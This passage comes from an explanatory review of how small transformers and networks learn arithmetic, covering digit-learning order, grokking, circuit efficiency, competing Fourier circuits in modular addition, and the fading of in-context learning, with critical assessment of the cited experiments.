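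Another result seems to fit the account poorly. When the loss on the hundreds digit was set to zero, the tens and units again stayed near 90% error, but the thousands digit also remained unreliable, even though it has the most direct signal. This may be a side effect of the reversed format, in which the model writes the untrained hundreds digit just before the thousands digit. The paper gives no error bars for these experiments, so the intermediate results deserve less confidence than the complete failures.

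### Interference in comparing and sorting

Zhao and colleagues use "shattered compositionality" to describe cases where a model learns subskills in reverse order or in parallel, especially when the half-learned subskills interfere with one another. They looked for this interference within a single task, which is a smaller scale than competition between whole representations of a task.

In the comparison task, the model saw two four-digit numbers and had to answer ">", "<" or "=". The correct procedure is to compare the first digits that differ and answer "=" only if no digits differ. The researchers deliberately included many close pairs in the training data, and the two numbers were identical in at least a fifth of the pairs. They then tested the model on pairs that differed in exactly one digit, such as 9157 and 1157.

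The model soon learned to compare the thousands digits, but around step 200 it got worse at comparing numbers that differed only in that digit, then improved again. Zhao and colleagues infer that it had begun to learn when to answer "=", and that three matching digits out of four made it more likely to give that answer. The same temporary decline occurred with other seeds.

The training data help explain this mistake. Under the sampling rules, only about eight of the 45,000 training pairs should differ in the thousands digit alone, while roughly 10,000 should be identical, so "=" was almost always right when the last three digits matched. The result is good evidence that two partly learned rules gave conflicting answers. Demonstrating competition in the counterfactual sense would still require training a model without equal pairs and checking that the setback disappears.

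Sorting four numbers involves a longer hierarchy. If the numbers have three or four digits, the model should compare lengths first and then digits from the left. It learned early to write numbers of the right lengths, then learned to compare digits in different positions mostly in parallel. For a while, it often ordered numbers by their digits even when their lengths differed. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it would begin its answer with 2, as though 2774 were the smallest. On a test designed to provoke this error, the error rate peaked at 78% at step 150 and later fell.

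Another kind of error, which Zhao and colleagues call a mixing error, lasted longer. The model sometimes combined parts of the inputs into new numbers, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. They compared lists in which the second and fourth digits gave opposite orders, as in 6589 and 6682, with lists in which they gave the same order, as in 6582 and 6689. Late in training, mixing errors occurred in 6.63% of the conflicting cases and 3.61% of the agreeing ones. They conclude that the separate digit comparisons compete with each other.

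Another of their tests suggests that copying contributes to the errors. The errors disappeared when the two middle numbers had different third digits, as in 6589 and 6672. When both numbers have 8 as their third digit, a copying circuit may take the next digit from the wrong number. Conflicting digits evidently make these errors more likely, but they also occur without any conflict, so competition between comparisons is at most a partial explanation.

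Zhao and colleagues also removed one subskill, comparing lengths, by training the model only on four-digit numbers. The model then reached 80% accuracy at ordering the first digits in 130 steps instead of 310. This comparison resembles a counterfactual test for competition, but more relevant practice could account for much of the gain. The test lists contained only four-digit numbers, and such lists made up all the training data in the faster run but only about one in sixteen examples in the slower one.

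### Larger and pretrained models

Transformers with about 20 million and 100 million parameters learned the digits of a sum in the same order, although they needed more steps. The order also appeared when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Pythia-1B on the same task. Pythia-1B got none of the sums right before fine-tuning and had still not mastered the task after 200,000 steps, but it again learned the highest digits first.

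These checks make it unlikely that the order is specific to very small networks or to training that starts from random weights, but they cover only the order. The digit-randomising test and the interference in comparing and sorting come from the small models.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten more capable language models on 50 school-level word problems, to which they added between one and six clauses, each contributing another term to the final sum. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew. Some mistakes left out a term or counted it twice, which Zhao and colleagues liken to mixing errors. The comparison is loose, and, as in the ten-step task, accuracy would fall with every added step even if no subskill interfered with any other. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and dated from 2024.

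Writing out intermediate steps had a much larger effect on learning than model size did. The small model normally needed about 60,000 training steps to learn addition. It needed about 10,000 when the training answers first grouped the digits by column, and about 1,000 when they also gave each column's total, as in 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19) = 2219. With the totals, the model still learned the thousands digit first, but then learned the other three almost simultaneously.

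### Supplying the running sum in multiplication

An intermediate result can make an even bigger difference in multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better. Both models quickly learned the product's two lowest digits and its highest, learned the third-lowest later, and never learned the other four.

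Those middle digits combine the most information. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two inputs. The running sum for output digit k is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor$$

where $c_k$ is the digit to write and $r_k$ the carry. For 12 × 34, the first running sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The next is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The last is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. Each running sum contains everything that the next column needs to know about the columns before it.

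Bai and colleagues then made the running sum an extra training target. They attached a simple linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and added its squared error to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{digits}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z^{h}_k-\hat c_k\big)^2$$

Here $z^h_k$ is the readout from head h when the model is about to write digit k, and λ sets the weight of the extra target. With this target, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy, though it still learned the digits from the outermost inwards.

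A second method, a kind of curriculum, reached 100%. The training text at first included the intermediate calculations, and the researchers removed a few more of these tokens in each pass through the data until only the question and answer were left. A linear probe recovered the running sum far more accurately from this model than from the model with standard training.

The two-layer transformer learned to multiply when trained with the extra target, which left the transformer itself unchanged. The architecture is therefore able to multiply, but ordinary training failed to find weights that do it. The University of Chicago's account of the study instead attributes the failure to an architecture that can't store and retrieve intermediate information.

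It is less clear that the running sum is a prerequisite. The extra target also supplies most of the answer, because the digit to write is the last digit of the running sum. Success with this help doesn't show that a model without it must fail, and later work found that a much smaller change worked nearly as well. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on the same task with no extra target. When they put a space between neighbouring digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right. Their single run without spaces got 1%.

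The space may help by giving the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. Satariyan and colleagues found that the internal state at the space before a digit varied systematically with the carry into that digit's column. To test whether the model used this information, they copied the state at that space from one problem into another with closely matched column sums but a different carry. For one of the middle digits, this changed the output to the digit implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. The effect was weaker for some other columns, where the model seemed to assemble the carry at a neighbouring position first.

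The copied state could hold either the carry or the running sum, since the matched pairs can't distinguish them. Either way, the network had learned to compute the kind of quantity that Bai and colleagues supplied. An internal running total may therefore still be a prerequisite for the middle digits, even though training on it separately isn't. Testing this would require checking whether the total forms before accuracy on those digits improves, and whether preventing it from forming stops that improvement. Satariyan and colleagues list the first check as future work.

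Other training choices matter too. Qiu and colleagues report that a deeper network trained with reversed answers multiplied five-digit numbers with 99.9% accuracy, without written steps. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model also wrote its answers in reverse but failed on four-digit numbers. Training on only 80,800 examples may be part of the reason, but neither paper isolates the cause.

In earlier work, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, the same group (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tracked operations instead of digit positions as a model learned to multiply a long number by a single digit. The model first mastered products that involve no carry, and then learned to compute carries. Its loss on examples that required adding a carry to the next product stayed flat until it could compute carries accurately. Using a carry correctly includes computing it, so the delay could arise solely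 because one skill contains the other.

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication seems to require information from distant positions only because of how researchers lay out the numbers. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 without an error in the tests. Transformers given the same grid learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on larger grids.

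Wei's result shows that the obstacle depends on the layout and the architecture as well as the task. But he trained his network on the correct result of every step, which is far more help than Bai and colleagues gave. His result is therefore weak evidence about whether a network could learn to multiply without forming any intermediate results.

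## Rival representations of the same arithmetic task

Competition can arise between complete solutions to a task as well as between parts of one answer, such as the digits of a sum. A network can answer every training question by memorising the answers or by applying a general rule, and its training score may be the same either way. Chen and colleagues' example, competition between sparse and dense representations, is of this kind. It comes from research on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly.

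### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in small transformers that filled in missing entries of tables. One table showed division modulo 97, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the other half before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right.

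The delay grows quickly as the training data shrink. On a table of rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries available, each 1% reduction in data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all additions modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it ended up using, which turns addition into rotation. They then measured how well the network did at earlier checkpoints with only this algorithm's contribution to the output, and with that contribution removed. The network memorised the training sums in the first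 1,400 epochs. The general algorithm formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on new sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement on new sums came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

The network therefore contained both solutions for thousands of epochs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as a source of noise that hampers the general one. This conflict in the output could occur even if neither solution slowed the other's growth, so showing competition in the counterfactual sense requires more evidence.

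### Sparse and dense subnetworks

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) is the source of the claim about sparse and dense representations. Its main task, sparse parity, is arithmetic only in a broad sense. The input is a row of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The three positions are fixed, but the network has to discover them. The paper discusses experiments on addition and division only briefly.

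Merrill and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 rows, using five seeds. To find the neurons that controlled the output, they removed as many as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. The remaining neurons formed the active subnetwork. It was dense during memorisation and became orders of magnitude smaller when accuracy on new rows jumped. By the end, it had six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. They could design networks of both sizes by hand that compute the product, and they speculate that training found something similar.

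They then traced the final six or eight neurons back through training. The average weight norm of these neurons (the overall size of their weights) was similar to that of the others until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights shrank. Soon these neurons alone could reproduce the whole network's predictions on new rows, and the rest of the network became worse at doing so.

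"Competition" here refers to these diverging norms and the change in which neurons control the predictions. Some of the divergence follows from the method, which defines the sparse subnetwork as the neurons with the largest incoming weights. The timing is more informative, because nothing in the method forces the norms to separate just before accuracy jumps. But many of the other neurons may have contributed little and would have shrunk under weight decay anyway. A test of competition, which Merrill and colleagues did not run, would keep the sparse subnetwork's neurons small throughout training and see whether the dense subnetwork lasted longer, although other neurons might take their place.

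The dense solution also did more than memorise. In the addition experiment, the network already got some new sums right before grokking, and the proportion matched that of sums whose reversed version, such as 5 + 3 for 3 + 5, was in the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern and a further conflict between training examples. That paper's network first learned pairs that appeared in both orders, while its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero before it learned them too.

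Later work shows that a general solution need not be sparse. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the computation was spread over a layer of 256 neurons:

$$\text{effective neurons}=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Here $a_j$ is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. The result is 256 if all the norms are equal and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. In ordinary training it was about 255 when the network had just fitted its training data, and fell to between 151 and 172 by the time accuracy on new sums reached 95%. This resembles Merrill and colleagues' finding.

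Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron's incoming weights received a gradient of the same size, without changing its direction. The network learned the same rotation algorithm with about 254 effective neurons, and its accuracy on new sums was 97.6% instead of 99.8%. Rescaling the gradients of a network that had already grokked spread out its computation too. Neurons normally fall out of use when their gradient is small relative to weight decay, so how concentrated the computation becomes depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

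A circuit can also shrink without having beaten a rival. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network that learned to find shortest paths and had a general circuit by about epoch 1,000. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, then reduced it to a smaller circuit, which could do the task by about epoch 3,000. The parts that disappeared had been necessary to the earlier circuit. Sparsity alone is therefore poor evidence of competition, although this process can't explain the sparse-parity result, where accuracy on new rows was at chance before the jump.

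### Circuit efficiency

Merrill and colleagues describe one solution replacing another, and Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a reason why this should happen. A network computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer. Once it gets every training question right, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its logits, which makes it more confident. Larger logits generally require larger weights, and weight decay penalises these:

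$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ is the list of all weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Shifting the work to a more efficient circuit leaves the training answers unchanged and reduces the penalty. Grokking then occurs if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn.

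Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the two circuits are fixed lookup tables, and training changes only their strengths, $w_G$ for the general circuit and $w_M$ for the memorising one. Both give the same training answers, so the loss on those answers depends only on $w_G+w_M$. Let $P_i$ be the weight norm that circuit i needs at strength 1. At strength w it needs $w^{1/\kappa}P_i$, where κ plays the role of the number of layers, since doubling every weight in a κ-layer network can multiply its output by $2^\kappa$. For κ below 2, the total loss is lowest when

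$$w_i\propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation uses κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the general one, so the best mixture gives the general circuit 2³ = 8 times the strength of the memorising circuit. When κ is 2 or more, the less efficient circuit gets no strength. The penalty strength α doesn't appear in the formula, so more weight decay shouldn't change which circuit prevails.

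The two circuits in this model compete, because each reduces the loss that the other could remove. When Varma and colleagues made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew, and the memorising circuit remained. Weight decay acted on the memorising circuit in both simulations, but that circuit was replaced only when a more efficient one was available.

### A critical amount of data

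A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, whereas a general circuit can handle it without changing. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random answers to get pure memorisation, and on large data sets to get almost purely general solutions. With more examples, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, but the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied a good deal between seeds.

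There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. A network that has learned the general rule should return to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than this. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 possible sums, then continued on small subsets. With 800 to 1,000 sums, some networks ended with about 70% accuracy on the full test. With fewer, accuracy fell to near zero, although the networks still got every training sum right. The drop came at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts.

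Ungrokking is the best evidence here for competition between complete solutions. The general circuit already answered every example in the smaller data set correctly, and weight decay had been applied earlier without destroying it. The circuit's decline is hard to explain unless memorising could now produce the same training answers with smaller weights. A more direct test would prevent the network from memorising the smaller data set and check whether the general circuit persisted.

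Near the critical size, a network might keep a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 randomly initialised networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended up clearly between failure and full generalisation, including one that reached 83% accuracy. But the task alone does not determine the critical size. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached roughly 70% accuracy, which ungrokked networks reached with less than half as many. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

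### Limits of the efficiency account

Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without it, even while the total weight norm rose throughout training. But Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), stronger weight decay clearly sped up grokking with the optimisers AdamW and Muon but not with Adam.

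*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay from a network that had already grokked a task about nested brackets, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the later compression of the solution but not generalisation. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment tests whether a network needs weight decay to keep a general solution, not to reach one.

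Much of the delay may be time spent finding the general circuit. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) worked out in advance which subspace (a limited set of directions for the network's number representations) the solution would occupy. Starting networks close to that subspace cut the median grokking step from 64,050 to 150. Memorising usually takes a few hundred steps, so a network that generalises at step 150 has little memorised material to displace. The result fits Varma and colleagues' condition that the general circuit is slow to learn, but it is also consistent with the memorised solution never having held the general one back.

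Attempts to predict grokking from the speeds of memorising and generalising have had mixed results. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated the model size at which the two would take equally long, and compared it with the size at which grokking began. In its weight-decay experiments, only 19 of 42 combinations of modulus and decay yielded both sizes. Adding the estimate did not improve a prediction based on the modulus and the amount of decay alone. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes competition as one of several proposed mechanisms and cites surveys stressing that more than one can operate.

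Memorising and generalising may share circuits. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data. Some questions took two steps. To name the employer of someone's mother, for example, the model first has to identify the mother. Erasing the model's internal representation of this intermediate answer harmed its recall of memorised wrong answers, though less than it harmed correct reasoning on new questions. Memorisation in these models therefore partly depended on the general computation.

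### Numbers on a circle

Even the general solution to modular addition has many versions, which may compete with one another. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, and on a seven-hour clock 3 + 5 = 1. A network can do this by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles.

The numbers needn't appear in their usual order. On a clock with p hours, a circle of frequency k places the number t at kt/p of a full turn. With seven hours and frequency 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Here 3 lies at 6/7 of a turn and 5 lies at 3/7. These add up to 9/7, which is the same position as 2/7, where 1 lies. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images, so a clock with an odd prime number of hours has (p − 1)/2 different circles.

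Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, used a clock with 59 hours, which has 29 circles. Their network represented each number n as an embedding $\mathbf{E}_n$, a list of 128 trainable values, and passed two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They measured the strength, or signal, of each circle with a Fourier transform:

$$\mathbf{F}_k=\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi i kn/p}\,\mathbf{E}_n,\qquad \text{signal}_k=\lVert\mathbf{F}_k\rVert^2$$

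Random embeddings contain some of every frequency, so all 29 circles were present in rough form at the start. After training with strong weight decay, usually only three to five remained, and the others' signals had fallen almost to zero.

### Which circles survive

To test whether the starting embedding affects which circles survive, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training data. A circle's survival rate had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal. They then changed only one circle's initial signal. That circle nearly always survived if its signal was far above average and rarely did if it was far below. The initial signal therefore affects survival as well as predicting it.

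Circles that grew faster in the first few steps, or shrank more slowly, also survived more often. A classifier that used early growth and initial signal predicted which circles would survive with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting that none will is right 83–90% of the time, so the classifier did little or no better than that baseline unless the test sample contained an unusually high share of survivors.

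More circles survived when the embeddings had more dimensions, which Ding and colleagues compare to an ecosystem with more resources. Fewer survived under stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, all of them survived, but the network failed to generalise.

The number of frequencies that survive training also depends on the type of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that one-layer transformers learn far fewer frequencies than simple one-layer networks, which learn essentially all of them. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the total signal in a transformer's embeddings, but about 75% in simpler networks.

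### Why the survivors need one another

Ding and colleagues removed all but one, two or three circles from trained networks. One circle could not solve the task, two still left a considerable loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. The surviving circles therefore cooperate, even if they competed with the circles that disappeared during training.

The geometry explains why. In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues identified, a circle of frequency k gives each candidate answer c to the sum a + b the score

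$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\Big)$$

On a 59-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.994, so it leads by only 0.006. A second circle puts the numbers in a different order, so close neighbours on one circle can be far apart on the other. Adding the scores from the circles with frequencies 1 and 8 raises the smallest lead to about 0.32. A single circle could work in principle, but it would need very large weights to turn its small lead into a confident answer, and weight decay penalises large weights.

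The network can learn the task with two circles instead of three. Ding and colleagues took the two circles that had become strongest in one run and started a new run with only those two in the embedding. The network reached a very low loss with just this pair, and faster than before. Two randomly chosen circles were not enough, and the network ended with at least three. When it started with only the strongest circle, others grew from zero and it finished with four.

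### An ecological model

Ding and colleagues looked for interactions between circles with equations inspired by ecology. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe the numbers of prey x and predators y:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y$$

The products xy represent encounters between the two species. A version with such products for every pair of circles fitted the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but it had so many free coefficients that the signals it predicted soon became unstable. They therefore dropped the products and used a linear equation:

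$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j+b_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal of circle i, and $b_i$ is a constant. A negative $\alpha_{ij}$ means circle i grows more slowly when circle j is strong, and a positive one means it grows faster. This equation reproduced the first 1,000 steps well, even when the fitting method pushed most coefficients to zero. Some pairs of circles appeared to compete and others to cooperate.

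The good fit is weak evidence that the circles affect one another. For 29 circles, the equation has 870 coefficients and allows every circle to change independently, with $\alpha_{ij}=0$ whenever i and j differ. Many of the signals also fall smoothly at the same time, which makes it easy to attribute one circle's decline to another when fitting the equation. A comparison with a model of independent circles would be useful, but Ding and colleagues don't report one.

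### Rivalry or independent decline

Weight decay could eliminate the losing circles by itself. With Ding and colleagues' settings, it shrinks each weight by 0.5% per step, so a circle that got no support from the gradient would retain less than 1% of its size after 1,000 steps. The gradient on the embeddings peaked around step 100 and was negligible after step 1,000, so weight decay is enough to explain the later part of the decline. It does not explain why the gradient did not sustain the losing circles earlier. Those circles may have been too weak from the start, or the stronger circles may already have removed most of the loss.

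He and colleagues prove that early in training, the frequencies within each neuron of a two-layer network with small starting weights grow without affecting one another. Each frequency grows faster as it gets stronger, and growth is fastest when the neuron's input and output weights are well aligned. One frequency can therefore come to dominate without holding the others back. For example, suppose two strengths start at 1 and 0.8, and each grows at a rate equal to its own square. When the first reaches 100, the second is only about 3.8.

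They call this competition, but it does not meet the counterfactual definition, because removing the leading frequency at this stage would not help the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise treats the frequencies as approximately independent and looks for the reason in the training data. The independence should break down once the network starts getting answers right, because every frequency then learns from the same shrinking loss. A frequency that loses within one neuron can still survive in others. The 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network together kept all 11 frequencies of a 23-hour clock.

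To test whether circles compete or decline independently, a researcher could take a circle that normally persists, hold it at zero throughout training, and see whether a circle that normally disappears now persists. If it disappeared on the same schedule as before, its decline would be independent. Removing a circle that would have disappeared anyway would serve as a control. Turning off weight decay can't settle the question, because both explanations predict that the circles that normally disappear would then persist. Strengthening one circle at the start is informative only if the researcher also measures how the others change.

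Ding and colleagues' single-circle experiment comes closest to this test. Erased circles grew back when the remaining one could not solve the task alone, so a circle that starts weak can still grow while there is loss left to reduce. This favours rivalry, but the researchers erased 28 circles at once, including some that would normally have cooperated with the remaining one. They also don't report whether any that grew back were circles that die in ordinary training.

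## Learning from context and learning by memory

In grokking, a general method replaces memorised answers. Some transformers change in the opposite direction, first learning to work out answers from examples in the prompt and then, after much more training, relying on memory instead. Experiments on this change give unusually detailed evidence that one strategy can help another form and later displace it.

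### Two ways to answer the same prompt

Suppose a prompt contains a handwritten character X with the label 24, a character Y with the label 25, and a new drawing of X for the model to label. In-context learning means using the information in the prompt, without any change to the weights. The model finds the example that resembles the new drawing and copies its label. In-weights learning means using an association stored in the weights during training, here between X and 24, so the model doesn't need the examples.

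If X always has the label 24 in training, both strategies give the right answer. They give different answers when the prompt contradicts the memorised label, for example by labelling X as 25 and Y as 24.

Small transformers usually learn from context with the same two-head circuit that predicts C after A B C A B. Here the first-layer head marks the label 24 as following X, and the second-layer head, called an induction head, copies the label with that mark.

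### In-context learning can fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that in-context learning can disappear after it has formed. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by one to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the last one, and each class kept its label throughout training. To test in-context learning, they relabelled two classes as 0 and 1 at random, so memorized labels were no help. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas earlier work with the same data had stopped at 500,000, before the peak.

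In-context learning declined more slowly with more classes, and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes delayed the decline. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Wider networks kept the ability longer, which suggested that in-context learning and memory compete for room in the network. Extra width might instead have improved in-context learning directly, so Singh and colleagues also trained networks on data where only one strategy worked. On that data, width reliably improved memory but not in-context learning.

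Their experiments with weight decay came closer to testing competition directly. Weight decay reduced the fading of in-context learning when applied only to the feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Weight decay on all layers prevented the fading for as long as the runs lasted, so the in-context circuit apparently needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the same kind of difference. However, the networks with weight decay on all layers learned little or nothing by memory, and too much decay brought the fading back.

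### A hybrid strategy takes over

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in a network small enough to analyse part by part. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. The data contained 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, some of them flipped or rotated versions of others, with 20 drawings in each class. Every prompt had two labelled characters and a query, the character to be labelled. One of the two labelled characters always came from the query's class.

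Four sets of test prompts distinguished the possible strategies.

| Test | Prompt | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The two classes have the labels 0 and 1 instead of their usual ones | The model uses the pairings in the prompt |
| In-weights | Neither the query's class nor its label appears in the examples | Memory alone is enough |
| Hybrid | The right label appears, but beside a character from another class | The model can pick the right label from those shown, using memory |
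| Flipped | The two examples have each other's usual labels | The model follows the prompt when memory disagrees |

Every test except the in-weights one compared only the two labels in the prompt, so guessing would score 50%. A score near zero on the flipped test means the model is relying on memory rather than context.

In-context learning dominated early. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use either strategy, and the flipped test showed it relying less on the prompt and more on memory. Yet pure in-weights learning barely developed. Even in a run 16 times as long, the network got only 0.08% of the in-weights test right, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. It reached 98.7% on the hybrid test.

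Singh and colleagues call the winning strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The network's weights store which label belongs to the query's class, but the network can produce that label reliably only if it appears somewhere in the prompt. Second-layer heads attend from the query to its usual label, regardless of which character is next to that label, and copy it. To check the copying, the researchers set how individual heads divided their attention between the two labels in the prompt. The more attention the correct label got, the more often the network gave it as the answer.

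A one-layer transformer learned this hybrid strategy equally well, so the strategy doesn't require two layers. But the two-layer network had come to depend on both. Removing the first layer's influence on where the second-layer heads attended cut accuracy on the hybrid test from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its influence on the information they retrieved cut accuracy to 59.3%. In-context learning needs the same kinds of connection between layers, which raised the possibility that the two strategies share parts.

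### Which parts the strategies share

Singh and colleagues swapped layers between checkpoints of the same run. When they replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as they had before the swap, except at checkpoints from the very start of training. The second layer of a network that used the hybrid strategy could therefore carry out in-context learning when paired with an earlier first layer. When they instead froze the first layer at some checkpoint, later changes to the second layer made little difference to behaviour.

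The switch therefore happened in the first layer. Its heads initially attended from each label to the character before it, as in-context learning requires. Later they attended from each label to itself, which removed the information about the preceding character. The second-layer heads continued to find a label and copy it.

Two strategies can share parts without one helping the other to form. To test for such help, the researchers trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, because they reassigned the labels in every prompt. The network made very little progress for a long time, even though it had no alternative strategy to learn. They then gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run and clamped them, holding them fixed while the rest of the network trained. With these weights in place, in-context learning formed quickly.

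The supplied weights came from a network that had once learned from context, so they might have preserved part of that ability. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on prompts that the hybrid strategy could solve. Only weights from checkpoints between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences allowed in-context learning to form. The network apparently builds a reusable label-copying mechanism while learning the hybrid strategy, then specialises it too much for in-context learning to reuse.

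This is good evidence that the second-layer mechanism was the bottleneck. It is slightly weaker evidence that the hybrid strategy normally supplies that mechanism, because assigning labels afresh changes the training signal in ways other than making memory useless. The clamping tests avoid this problem by keeping the data the same, but they give the network part of the in-context circuit. Supplying a trained first layer instead would be a useful comparison, similar to the one Gopalani and Hu made between attention and other components.

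The researchers also continued training the hybrid-only network on the original data, where both strategies work. In-context learning appeared for a while and then faded when they started from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when they started from later ones. A partly formed hybrid strategy can help in-context learning, while a fully formed one blocks it.

In-context learning affected the hybrid strategy much less than the hybrid strategy affected it. In another run, blocking first-layer heads from attending to the previous position prevented in-context learning altogether, but the hybrid strategy developed on much the same schedule as before. By the counterfactual definitions, in-context learning is therefore not a prerequisite for the hybrid strategy and is hardly a competitor to it.

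Different starting weights changed the timing but not the overall pattern. In-context learning also did not depend on a few heads that happened to start in a favourable state. When the researchers disabled the three first-layer heads that mattered most in the original run, it still formed from the same starting weights, only slightly later. The architecture mattered more. These small attention-only networks developed in-context learning with only one of the three position-encoding methods tested. With feed-forward layers and only five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then returned, so a decline is not always permanent.

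### Coopetition and a toy model

Singh and colleagues describe this mixture of help and rivalry as "coopetition", a term from game theory for competitors who also cooperate. They give three conditions for a strategy to appear even though another will eventually replace it:

- It is useful, meaning that it lowers the training loss.
- It is on the way, because its circuit is close to those the network passes through while learning the final strategy.
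- It is fast enough to form before the final strategy is complete.

The speed condition may explain why in-context learning sometimes never appears. In-context learning did not form with 1,600 classes and five drawings of each, a dataset with much less to memorise. The researchers suggest that the hybrid strategy then develops too quickly.

They expressed the three conditions in a toy model with four trainable vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**. The target values have asterisks. In-context learning requires **a**, **b** and **c**, and the hybrid strategy requires **d**, **b** and **c**. The loss is

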